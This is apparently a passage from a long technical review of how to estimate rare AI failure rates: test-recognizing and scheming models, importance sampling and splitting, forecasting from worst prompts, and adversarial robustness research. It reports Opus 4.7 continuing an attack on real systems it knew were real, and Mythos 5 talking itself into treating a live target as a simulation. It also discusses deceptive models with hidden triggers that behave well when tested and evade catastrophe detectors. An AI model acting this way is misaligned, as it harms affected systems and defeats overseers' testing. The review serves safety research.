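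The way a model is used also changes after testing. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. If one kind of request always causes a failure and makes up one in ten million test inputs, three million tests have a 74% chance of including no such request. If that kind of request then makes up one in a thousand inputs in a new product, the rate of failures it causes rises by a factor of 10,000, although the model hasn't changed.

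Attackers deliberately change the distribution of inputs and can repeat any input that works, so a failure rate from random testing and the interval around it don't apply to them. The number of attempts skilled attackers need, which Anthropic's bounty programs counted, is a more useful measure of this risk.

Copies of a model also tend to fail together because they have the same parameters. If a news event triggers a bad behavior, a million copies may misbehave on the same day. The expected number of failures is no higher than if they were spread over several years, but developers have no time to retrain after the first one. Testing more copies before the event doesn't help.

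Using different models as checks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Programmers used to hope that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. Suppose two monitors each miss a random half of the most difficult 2% of dangerous actions and catch all the others. Each misses 1% overall. If their failures were independent, they would both miss the same action one time in 10,000, but they actually do so one time in 200, even if nobody is trying to fool them.

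Shared failures can also stay hidden for a long time. Butler and Finelli give an example of program versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers might then assume the versions fail independently and calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low.

### Models that recognize tests

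A model that can tell when it is being tested makes the sample unrepresentative however carefully developers choose the inputs. If it recognizes a share *s* of the tests and always behaves well on those, only the remaining (1 − *s*)*n* tests reveal anything about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in those situations becomes

$$\frac{3}{(1-s)\,n}.$$

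If the model recognizes 99% of tests, three million clean tests provide only as much evidence as 30,000 it doesn't recognize, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognizes every test, no number of tests is enough. Developers also don't know what share of tests the model recognizes, so they can't correct the bound with any confidence.

A scheming model could be dangerous even if it recognized no tests. Hubinger considered a model that misbehaves at random, hoping to pass the tests and then do harm at least once in use. If it behaves well with probability *r* each time, its chance of success is

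$$r^n(1-r^m),$$

which is highest when *r*ᵐ = *n*/(*n* + *m*). Its chance of misbehaving during deployment is then *m*/(*n* + *m*), almost exactly the result from the uniform prior. So the prior that seems too pessimistic for an ordinary program is about right for this model.

Mistaken beliefs about testing can also raise the measured failure rate. In the incidents Help Net Security describes, the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to real systems. Mythos 5 noted it was on the live internet and that its actions would be a real attack, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached real systems but kept attacking.

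If Mythos 5 would have stopped had it believed the target was real, tests that look artificial may exaggerate how often it does harm in ordinary use. Opus 4.7's behavior shows that developers can't count on this. AISI could not tell when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, so its 8.2% figure could overestimate or underestimate how often agents knowingly attack real targets.

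### Stronger priors

One objection to the uniform prior is that it ignores everything developers know about a system. Before any tests, it assigns a 50% probability to the system failing more than half the time. Someone with good reasons to expect a low failure rate should start from a more favorable prior and will need fewer tests.

Littlewood and Strigini show how strong such a prior has to be. In the simplest version of their model, the median time to the next failure after *t*₀ hours of clean testing is *b* + *t*₀, where *b* expresses prior confidence as equivalent hours of clean testing. To claim a median of a million hours after 1,000 hours of testing, engineers have to start with *b* = 999,000. The test then contributes only 0.1% of the claimed median, and the rest comes from what they already believed.

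Past success is a weak basis for that much confidence. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable system *k* times out of *k*, the same kind of reasoning gives a chance of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) that it will do so again, or 86% after five successes. This estimate also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when each AI model is meant to do things its predecessor couldn't.

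In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini suggested paying more attention to the probability that a system has no dangerous faults at all. This helps most with systems that will run for a long time. Suppose developers are 90% sure that a system can never fail, and make the most pessimistic assumption about its failure rate if it can. After three million clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next three million uses is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. Over the next billion uses, it is at most 9.8%, a figure that comes almost entirely from the initial 90% confidence rather than the tests.

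That kind of confidence might be justified for a small program with a proof of correctness or a computer with no network connection, but it is hard to justify for a language model, which assigns some probability to almost any sequence of words.

### Staged deployment and separate safeguards

Developers can also release a system to a few users first and add more as evidence accumulates. Littlewood and Strigini mention the related option of setting looser requirements when a system first enters service. They would openly treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, rather than stretch the technical evidence to support a stricter claim.

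Under Hubinger's formula, staging doesn't change the total chance of a failure. If a system passes *n* tests, then *m*₁ uses in a trial, then *m*₂ in wide release, its chance of getting through both stages is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m_1+1}\cdot\frac{n+m_1+1}{n+m_1+m_2+1}=\frac{n+1}{n+m_1+m_2+1},$$

the same as for a single release of *m*₁ + *m*₂ uses. The benefit is that a failure is more likely to happen while the system is small enough to stop and repair. Staging therefore works well for failures that people can survive and learn from, but not for a catastrophe that even one copy could cause.

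Repairs also weaken the evidence from failure-free testing, because a fix can introduce a new fault. In some large conventional systems, fixes eventually became as likely to make things worse as better. An AI developer who retrains a model after each failure has to decide how much of the evidence from the old version still applies to the new one.

A system that can survive one failure is much safer than one that can't. Hubinger found that the chance of at least *d* failures is roughly the chance of one failure raised to the power *d*, so a 1% risk of one failure means a 0.01% risk of two. This is a strong reason to design systems in which no single error is catastrophic, although the calculation doesn't hold if the failures have a common cause.

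UK nuclear regulators similarly limited the reliability that anyone could claim for safety-critical software. The guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite never allowed claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 per demand, so designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. Littlewood and Strigini later rejected a single limit for all software, because a reactor protection system might need only a few lines of code while air traffic control depends on huge networks of programs.

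The aircraft limit of 10⁻⁹ did not cover software faults. The certification standard for aircraft software prescribed good development practices rather than a numerical failure rate, because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* explains that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

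Some engineers conclude that numerical targets for software waste effort and tempt people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini replied that people who disagree about which practices are safer are already disagreeing about probabilities. They complained that after 20 years there was still little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked, and that nobody had recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

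Such records would help because an argument for safety is only as reliable as its assumptions. If a developer argues that a model can't cause a catastrophe without internet access, a cautious estimate of the risk has to include the probability that the model has access after all. If that probability is one in 1,000, the argument can't support a claim that the risk is one in a million, however sound the rest of it is. Anthropic's three break-ins began with this kind of error, in environments its staff believed were sealed.

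## Estimating failures too rare to observe

By the rule of three, three million tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in a million. This limit applies when the tests record only whether the model failed. Researchers have estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion by also recording how close the model came to failing or what happened inside the network.

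### The catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) makes the case for estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Its example is an AI engineering assistant *M* that reads a project description *x* and suggests an action *M*(*x*). A catastrophe detector *C* outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The tail risk is the probability

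$$P_{x\sim D}\big(C(M(x))=1\big)$$

for inputs drawn from a distribution *D*. The Center assumes that running the detector on every action in deployment would cost too much. Blocking an action could also be catastrophic in itself if there is no safe alternative.

*D* can also be the distribution of attacks that a red team's procedure generates, rather than ordinary traffic. A team that finds nothing in 10,000 attempts may still have had a one-in-a-billion chance of success on each. If developers could estimate that chance, they could train the model to lower it, which would be a form of relaxed adversarial training.

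Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 directions at once, and researchers find a feature inside the model that pushes actions in each direction. If each feature is active on one input in 100, and the features are independent, the tail risk is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40}.$$

A few thousand ordinary inputs would be enough to measure how often each feature is active. The weak point is that the estimate assumes the features activate independently. If all 20 always switch on together, the tail risk is one in 100.

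### Modeling activations layer by layer

The Center looked for ways to automate this kind of reasoning. If the detector is also a neural network, then *M* followed by *C* is a single network that outputs 0 or 1.

1. Describe the inputs with a distribution from some simple family.
2. Work out what the next layer does to that distribution, and replace the result with the closest member of the family.
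3. Repeat until the last layer, and read off the probability of a 1.

The Gaussian method uses bell curves in many dimensions, which a mean and a covariance describe completely. Many layers replace negative values with zero, so their output no longer follows a bell curve. The method keeps only the output's mean and covariance and continues as if it still did. For example, a unit with mean 0 and variance 1 comes out with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34.

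Suppose the final score has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector reports a catastrophe when the score exceeds 6. The Gaussian estimate of the risk is about 10⁻⁹, although nobody has seen a score near 6. Now suppose one input in a million contains a trigger that sends the score to 10. The true risk is about 10⁻⁶, but the trigger adds only 0.0001 to the variance, so the estimate hardly changes. The Center describes a similar problem with a second method, which models activations as sums of independent features. A "lethality" feature might be very informative about catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical inputs, so the method might never learn it.

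Working one layer at a time also loses information. Suppose a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes the same function again in the next layer, and checks that the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. Partly for this reason, the Center considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly because it is easy to explain.

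No efficient method is likely to give accurate estimates for every possible network, since the general problem is at least NP-hard. The Center replies with the example of a logical formula with 200 clauses. A random assignment of true and false to its variables satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If the clauses were independent, the assignment would satisfy all of them with probability (7/8)²⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹². This is exactly the average probability over randomly chosen formulas, even though finding a satisfying assignment may be infeasible. But the estimate could be badly wrong for a formula that someone chose because it has many solutions. Training chooses a network in a similar way, so the Center hopes to start from an estimate for a random network and update it with whatever information training used.

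In its experiments up to that point, the Center had not done better than importance sampling, a much older technique that does look for bad inputs.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event common, then corrects for having done so. Samples come from a proposal distribution *q* instead of the real distribution *p*, and the more *q* exaggerates how often a failure occurs, the less that failure counts:

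$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ fails}]\right].$$

For example, suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain code word, which appears in one in a million prompts. A tester puts the word into half of 1,000 test prompts and sees about 500 failures. This makes the word 500,000 times as common as it really is, so each failure counts as 0.000002 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million.

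This method can underestimate the failure rate when the proposal rarely samples some of the failures. Suppose a second code word that the tester doesn't know about is just as rare and also causes failures, so the true rate is two in a million. In 1,999 out of 2,000 such experiments, the second word never appears and the estimate is about half the true rate. In the remaining one, it appears once with a weight of 2, and the estimate is about one in 500. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over all experiments is correct, but a single experiment will almost certainly give too low a figure, with no sign that anything is missing.

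Researchers have used these techniques on two different quantities. A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a given prompt causes it only occasionally, when the model's random choice of words goes badly. The overall risk combines the two:

$$P(\text{failure})=\sum_x D(x)\,P(\text{bad output}\mid x).$$

Estimating *P*(bad output | *x*) for a typical prompt *x* misses a model that fails only on rare prompts, while searching for bad prompts misses a model that fails occasionally on every prompt.

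### Rare inputs to small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a random input makes a language model choose a particular token. The models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely next token. The true probabilities ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, and the researchers measured them by running about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs. Each method was limited to 65,536 (2¹⁶) inputs. With that many, ordinary sampling has about a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event even once.

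Two of the four methods are forms of importance sampling that use the model's gradients to find inputs likely to produce the target token. The other two extrapolate from activations or output scores. One of these, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each activation into a part that favors the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This produces 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

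Importance sampling performed best in this comparison. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, came to a different conclusion on the same benchmark. They found that importance sampling often failed to discover any input that produced the rarest tokens, and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton used a measure of error that is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

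They proposed an error measure that stays finite at zero. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, it is

$$B(q\,|\,p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt,$$

where ε is a tiny constant and α sets the relative cost of estimates that are too low. It is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting its honest estimate. After rescaling for rarity, and ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both cost about 3.0 at α = 1.5. At α = 2, the high estimate costs 1.4 and the low one 6.7, which suits a developer who is more afraid of missing a danger than of a false alarm.

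Their own estimator uses multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of fairly common ones. A probability of 10⁻⁹ is the product of nine probabilities of one in ten, each of which needs only a modest sample to estimate. The method works on the activations just before the output:

1. Start with a population of typical activations, and score each by how far the target token is from being the model's top choice.
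2. Keep the activations that score above a threshold, and record what fraction they were.
3. Copy the survivors to restore the population, then move the copies around at random without letting any fall below the threshold.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until the target token wins. The estimate is the product of the recorded fractions.

When underestimates and overestimates were about equally bad, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were much worse, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The spread of errors across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the setting, so an individual estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The reference values are also imprecise for the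 lowest probabilities, because 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four examples of an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

Splitting also depends on a fitted distribution of activations and, like latent adversarial training, may reach activations that no text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore treat their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as safety guarantees.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

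Jones and colleagues estimated risks for full-sized models by extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. A prompt that never produced a harmful answer during testing still has some elicitation probability, and the highest of these probabilities grow predictably as the number of prompts increases. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, then for large *n*

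$$-\log Q(n)\approx c\,n^{-k}.$$

The researchers fitted *c* and *k* to the ten highest values in a test and extended the curve. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. Testing ten times as many prompts then reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, so two more tenfold increases reduce it to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

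Measuring an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ by sampling would take millions of answers. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by choosing one harmful sentence and calculating the probability that the model would write it. This method misses every other wording. They generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested two Claude models and their base versions. The baseline in the table fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a line to the top ten.

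| Forecast | Average error, top-ten method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold, from 1,000 prompts | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, or 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were very far off. Forecasts from the top-ten method were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

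In a smaller check, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any prompt would produce it more than half the time. They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

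These forecasts extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, and the test prompts came from the same source as the deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the curve to continue to billions of queries, but checking that would take as many queries. They also didn't study attackers who adapt to the model.

The forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* extrapolates across models instead of prompts. It measures the failure rates of interpolated, failure-prone versions of a model, then extends the trend to the model of interest. The trend was linear on a logarithmic scale, but the post warns that this may not hold in other settings.

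### Rare outputs on a fixed prompt

A developer may also want to know how often a particular prompt leads to harm. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Some of this increase could come from errors by the automated judge, since mislabeling one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful would by itself flag about 63% of the questions.

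To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, the researchers sampled from an unsafe version of the same model (the proposal), made by adding a vector to the model's activations that steers it away from refusing. The unsafe version can also write just the first few words before the original model finishes the answer, so that only those words affect the weight. If the unsafe version agrees to help half the time and the original does so 0.02% of the time, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002 / 0.5, or 0.0004. When 125 of 500 answers are harmful, the estimate is 125 × 0.0004 / 500, or 10⁻⁴. With 500 ordinary samples from the original model, the chance of seeing even one harmful answer would be only about 5%.

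For harmful answers, and for flattery and invented facts in two of the models, the estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, 10,000 samples can't confirm a probability much below 10⁻⁴, so the paper's far smaller estimates are unverified.

Small changes in wording also had a large effect. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had an estimated 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. The most dangerous of 25 harmless-looking rewrites raised that chance to 19%. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to risk in deployment, but a forecast like that of Jones and colleagues can use estimates for many prompts. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their rewritten questions to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70%, and report that the predictions were reliable.

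*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tested much rarer outputs. Its method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original, and uses the copy as the proposal distribution. The training requires a signal that points toward the event, but not examples of the event, which may be impossible to collect. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command.

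The penalty matters because an answer's weight is a product over its tokens. If the copy makes each of 50 tokens 10% more likely, the weight changes by a factor of 117. The method therefore strengthens the penalty whenever the weights in a training batch become too uneven. Even so, the weights can look stable when the copy has missed an important way for the event to happen.

The researchers used GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. They tested more than 300 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output, with probabilities down to 10⁻⁹. They chose such events because the estimates are easy to check. The model assigns a probability to every token at each step, so the researchers could tell how likely the target token was even when it didn't appear. For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷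 and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events below 10⁻⁷ were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The probability of a harmful plan can't be checked this easily, so it is unclear how well the method would estimate it.

### Models that fail deliberately

All these methods take the input distribution as given. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. For prompts written in 2026, an estimate of almost zero would be accurate but would give no warning of the failure in 2032. A forecast from elicitation probabilities would fail in the same way, because the worst ordinary prompts lie on a smooth curve that contains no information about the trigger.

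Adding future dates to the test distribution would help with this model, but not with one that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. A search over inputs can't approach the factors step by step, because a nearly correct pair has no more effect than any other wrong pair. Methods that model activations can work without the factors, but they fit their distributions to ordinary activations, in which the part of the network that responds to the factors may never have been active. Hilton still considers methods that examine a model's internals more promising than those that use only its inputs and outputs.

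The Alignment Research Center is hopeful mainly because even a very careful deceptive model will sometimes mistake a test for a real opportunity. Suppose it does so on one in a billion inputs, while an honest model would cause the same complex catastrophe by accident on one in 10⁴⁰. Even an estimate that was wrong by a factor of a million could then be accurate enough to distinguish the two models.

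This works only if the detector is good enough. If it also raises a false alarm on one input in a million, the two models have estimated risks of 1.001 and 1.000 in a million, a difference too small for any existing method to measure. The Center's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector and give it extra time, the chance to question the stronger model, and permission to flag anything it doesn't understand. A detector that catches only a small share of catastrophes would lower the estimate but still leave a difference between the models. If the stronger model can find harmful actions that the detector can never recognize, it can take those, and its estimated risk will be the same as an honest model's. Angell and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could evade their judge.

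A deceptive model may also predict a future input that its testers can't foresee or produce. The Center concedes that wider test distributions won't catch every such case. It hopes to build estimators that predict future inputs as well as the model does, so that the estimate also covers the inputs the model predicts. None of the language-model experiments described here tested a model that was hiding a behavior.

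## Whether robust models learn more human-like representations

Some researchers think that robustness reveals what a model has learned, which a low failure rate, whether measured or estimated, doesn't. To resist small changes to a picture, a network may have to rely on the features people use, such as the shape of an ear, rather than on faint patterns in the pixels. Robustness would then be evidence of perceptual alignment, which means that a model detects the same things in an input as people do. The experiments on robust representations don't test value alignment, a different property, which means that a model pursues the goals people want it to.

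### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the correct label *y* is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of *y f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input:

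$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust, like the 10,000 weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example. Models trained in the ordinary way use both robust and non-robust features, because training rewards anything that predicts the label. Ilyas and colleagues claim that adversarial examples exploit the non-robust ones. On their account, the altered panda contains patterns that distinguish gibbons in the training data, although people can't see them.

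To test the claim, they first built a dataset of mostly robust features, using an adversarially trained network as a filter.

1. They took a training picture, for example of a frog, and recorded the activations in the network's last layer before the output.
2. They started from another picture chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations.
3. They labeled the result "frog" and added it to the new dataset.

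They then trained new networks on these pictures in the ordinary way. The table gives the networks' accuracy on the original CIFAR10 test pictures at two limits on the size of the attack.

| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial, on the original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
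| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on pictures filtered by a non-robust network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ordinary training produced a fairly robust network once the pictures contained mostly robust features, so part of the vulnerability comes from the data.

In the second dataset, only non-robust features matched the labels. The researchers altered each picture slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then gave it the label of that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labeled "cat". Although the whole dataset looked mislabeled, networks trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR10 pictures (guessing would give about 10%) and 87.9% of pictures in a nine-class version of ImageNet (guessing would give about 11%).

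These networks had learned to recognize real cats from changes that people can't see. The wrong labels were random, and a later analysis found that a small amount of robust information had leaked into them. But Ilyas and colleagues also made a version in which every picture of a given class received the same wrong label. Relying on any visible feature would then lead to the wrong answer, yet accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%.

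Not every adversarial example exploits non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular network. Non-robust features may also be less alien than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are and whether a network can learn good general representations from them alone.

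The results matter for transparency, which Hubinger's scheme depends on. If a network relies on patterns people can't see, no explanation of its decisions can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

### Inverting and editing pictures

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of one picture, say of a dog, until it produced the same last-layer activations in a network as another picture, say of a bird. With an ordinary network, the result still looked like the dog, but with an adversarially trained network, it looked like the bird. This worked even for pictures of things outside the training classes.

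They also changed pictures to increase the activation of a single unit. In an ordinary network this usually produced meaningless patterns, but in a robust network each unit tended to produce the same recognizable feature whatever the starting picture. By stopping early, they could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph and leave the rest intact.

Both procedures follow the network's gradient, which shows how changing each pixel would change an activation or score. Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks. Engstrom and colleagues explain this by describing adversarial training as a "human prior". It trains the network to ignore small changes that people ignore, which encourages it to use the features people use.

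### Metamers

The evidence from inversion and editing consists mostly of example pictures that look right to researchers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran controlled tests with human participants, using model metamers. A model metamer is a picture or sound that produces almost the same activations as a natural one at some stage of a network, but may otherwise be completely different. To make each one, they started from noise and adjusted it until its activations matched those of the natural picture or sound. If a network ignores only the differences that people ignore, people should be able to recognize its metamers.

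Adversarial examples show that a network reacts to differences people don't notice, and unrecognizable metamers show that it also ignores some that people do notice. A learned judge that ignores such differences might give gibberish the same score as a good answer.

Participants sorted pictures into 16 categories or chose which of 793 words they had heard. Their accuracy fell to near chance on metamers from the latest stages of all ten standard image networks, although the networks still classified these metamers correctly. Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in both vision and hearing, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, late-stage metamers were harder to recognize than natural pictures and sounds.

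More robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 image networks, the correlation between robustness and metamer recognizability was 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks it was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognizable, but that it isn't the robustness itself. High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network represents images as people do.

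Other networks also failed to recognize most late-stage metamers from a standard network, but recognized more of those from adversarially trained networks. This suggests that adversarial training removes quirks of individual networks. Passing the metamer test is weak evidence of human-like representations by itself, since a network that copied its input would pass.

### Mistakes that people share

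Another way to compare people with networks is to check whether they make the same mistakes. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked CIFAR10 pictures that had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right on average. The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labeled object. On about 280 of those (39%), most of the raters made the same mistake as the network.

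People therefore shared only about 11% of the network's errors. Some attacks on a robust network change what a picture seems to show, but most of the errors in this test were not ones that people also made. The panel was small. The pictures were also chosen because the network had failed on them, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary mistakes.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used robust networks to alter pictures so that people would miscategorize them. Participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. Changes designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect, but with changes of the same size designed using a robust network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, participants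 chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

Spread evenly, these changes would move each color value by about 20 of its 255 steps, compared with about one step for the panda picture. But blending in part of a real picture from the target category had no effect at that size, so the robust network had produced unusually efficient changes. People still needed changes about twice as large as a similar robust network did to be disrupted as much.

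This kind of perceptual alignment has a drawback for safety. A network that responds to pictures much as people do is also useful for finding ways to deceive them, and reward models learn from people's judgments.

### Smoothness as a rival explanation

Robust networks may produce recognizable gradients simply because their outputs change gradually as the input changes. Ilyas and colleagues analyze a simple case in which this smoothness is enough to produce them. Two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ, and the gradient of the best ordinary classifier points along Σ⁻¹μ.

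Suppose a classifier uses two features. Depending on the class, the first has a mean of 1 or -1, with a variance of 1, and the second has a mean of 0.1 or -0.1, with a variance of 0.01. Both predict the class equally well, but the classifier is ten times as sensitive to the second. Its gradient points 79° away from the line between the two class means, so moving an input along the gradient produces something unlike a typical member of either class. Robust training acts as if the variances were larger and more equal. At one attack strength, the effective variances are about 2.6 and 1.1, and the angle shrinks to 8°. The gradient then points toward the other class, even though the calculation doesn't involve human vision.

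Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general explanation. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. If a network is less sensitive to changes that lead out of this part than to changes within it, its gradients will roughly resemble natural images. They found this pattern in adversarially trained networks, but also in networks made smoother without searching for adversarial examples, either by penalizing large gradients during training or by averaging the network's answers over random noise.

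They also describe excessive robustness. This fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that image changes designed using a network disrupted human perception less efficiently when the network had been trained against larger changes.

The metamer experiments are harder to explain by smoothness alone. Feather and colleagues compared two redesigned networks that were about equally robust, but one had much more recognizable metamers. They also made metamers smoother by penalizing sharp differences between neighboring pixels. This helped people recognize metamers from an ordinary network, but less than adversarial training did. The test is indirect, because it smooths the picture rather than the network. Smoothness probably explains much of how robust gradients look, but not all the differences in what networks ignore.

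### The size of a category

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how far robust networks still are from human perception. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with high confidence, usually above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. They then estimate how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

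$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the λ's are the variances along the samples' principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, *d* is 10.

A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Photographs of one class had a participation ratio (roughly, the number of directions in which the images vary) of about 10, while the images that an ordinary network assigned to that class had a ratio of about 3,060. If each direction allowed only two values, 10 directions would give about a thousand images and 3,060 would give about 10⁹²¹. With that many images in a class, almost any image would be close to one the network classifies as a cat, which is how the researchers explain adversarial examples.

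Across 18 networks, more robust networks tended to have lower participation ratios, but even the most robust had ratios of about 250. Most samples from the manifolds looked like noise to people. A few classes in the most robust networks had ratios between 80 and about 300, and their samples included recognizable dogs, horses and deer, which the researchers call "sparks of alignment".

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. People would still recognize a cat if every pixel had slight noise added, so they accept many more images as cats than the dataset contains. The sampling method may also inflate the networks' ratios. If a small change to random noise is enough for a network to assign it to the target class, the samples stay close to the noise they started from and vary in almost every direction.

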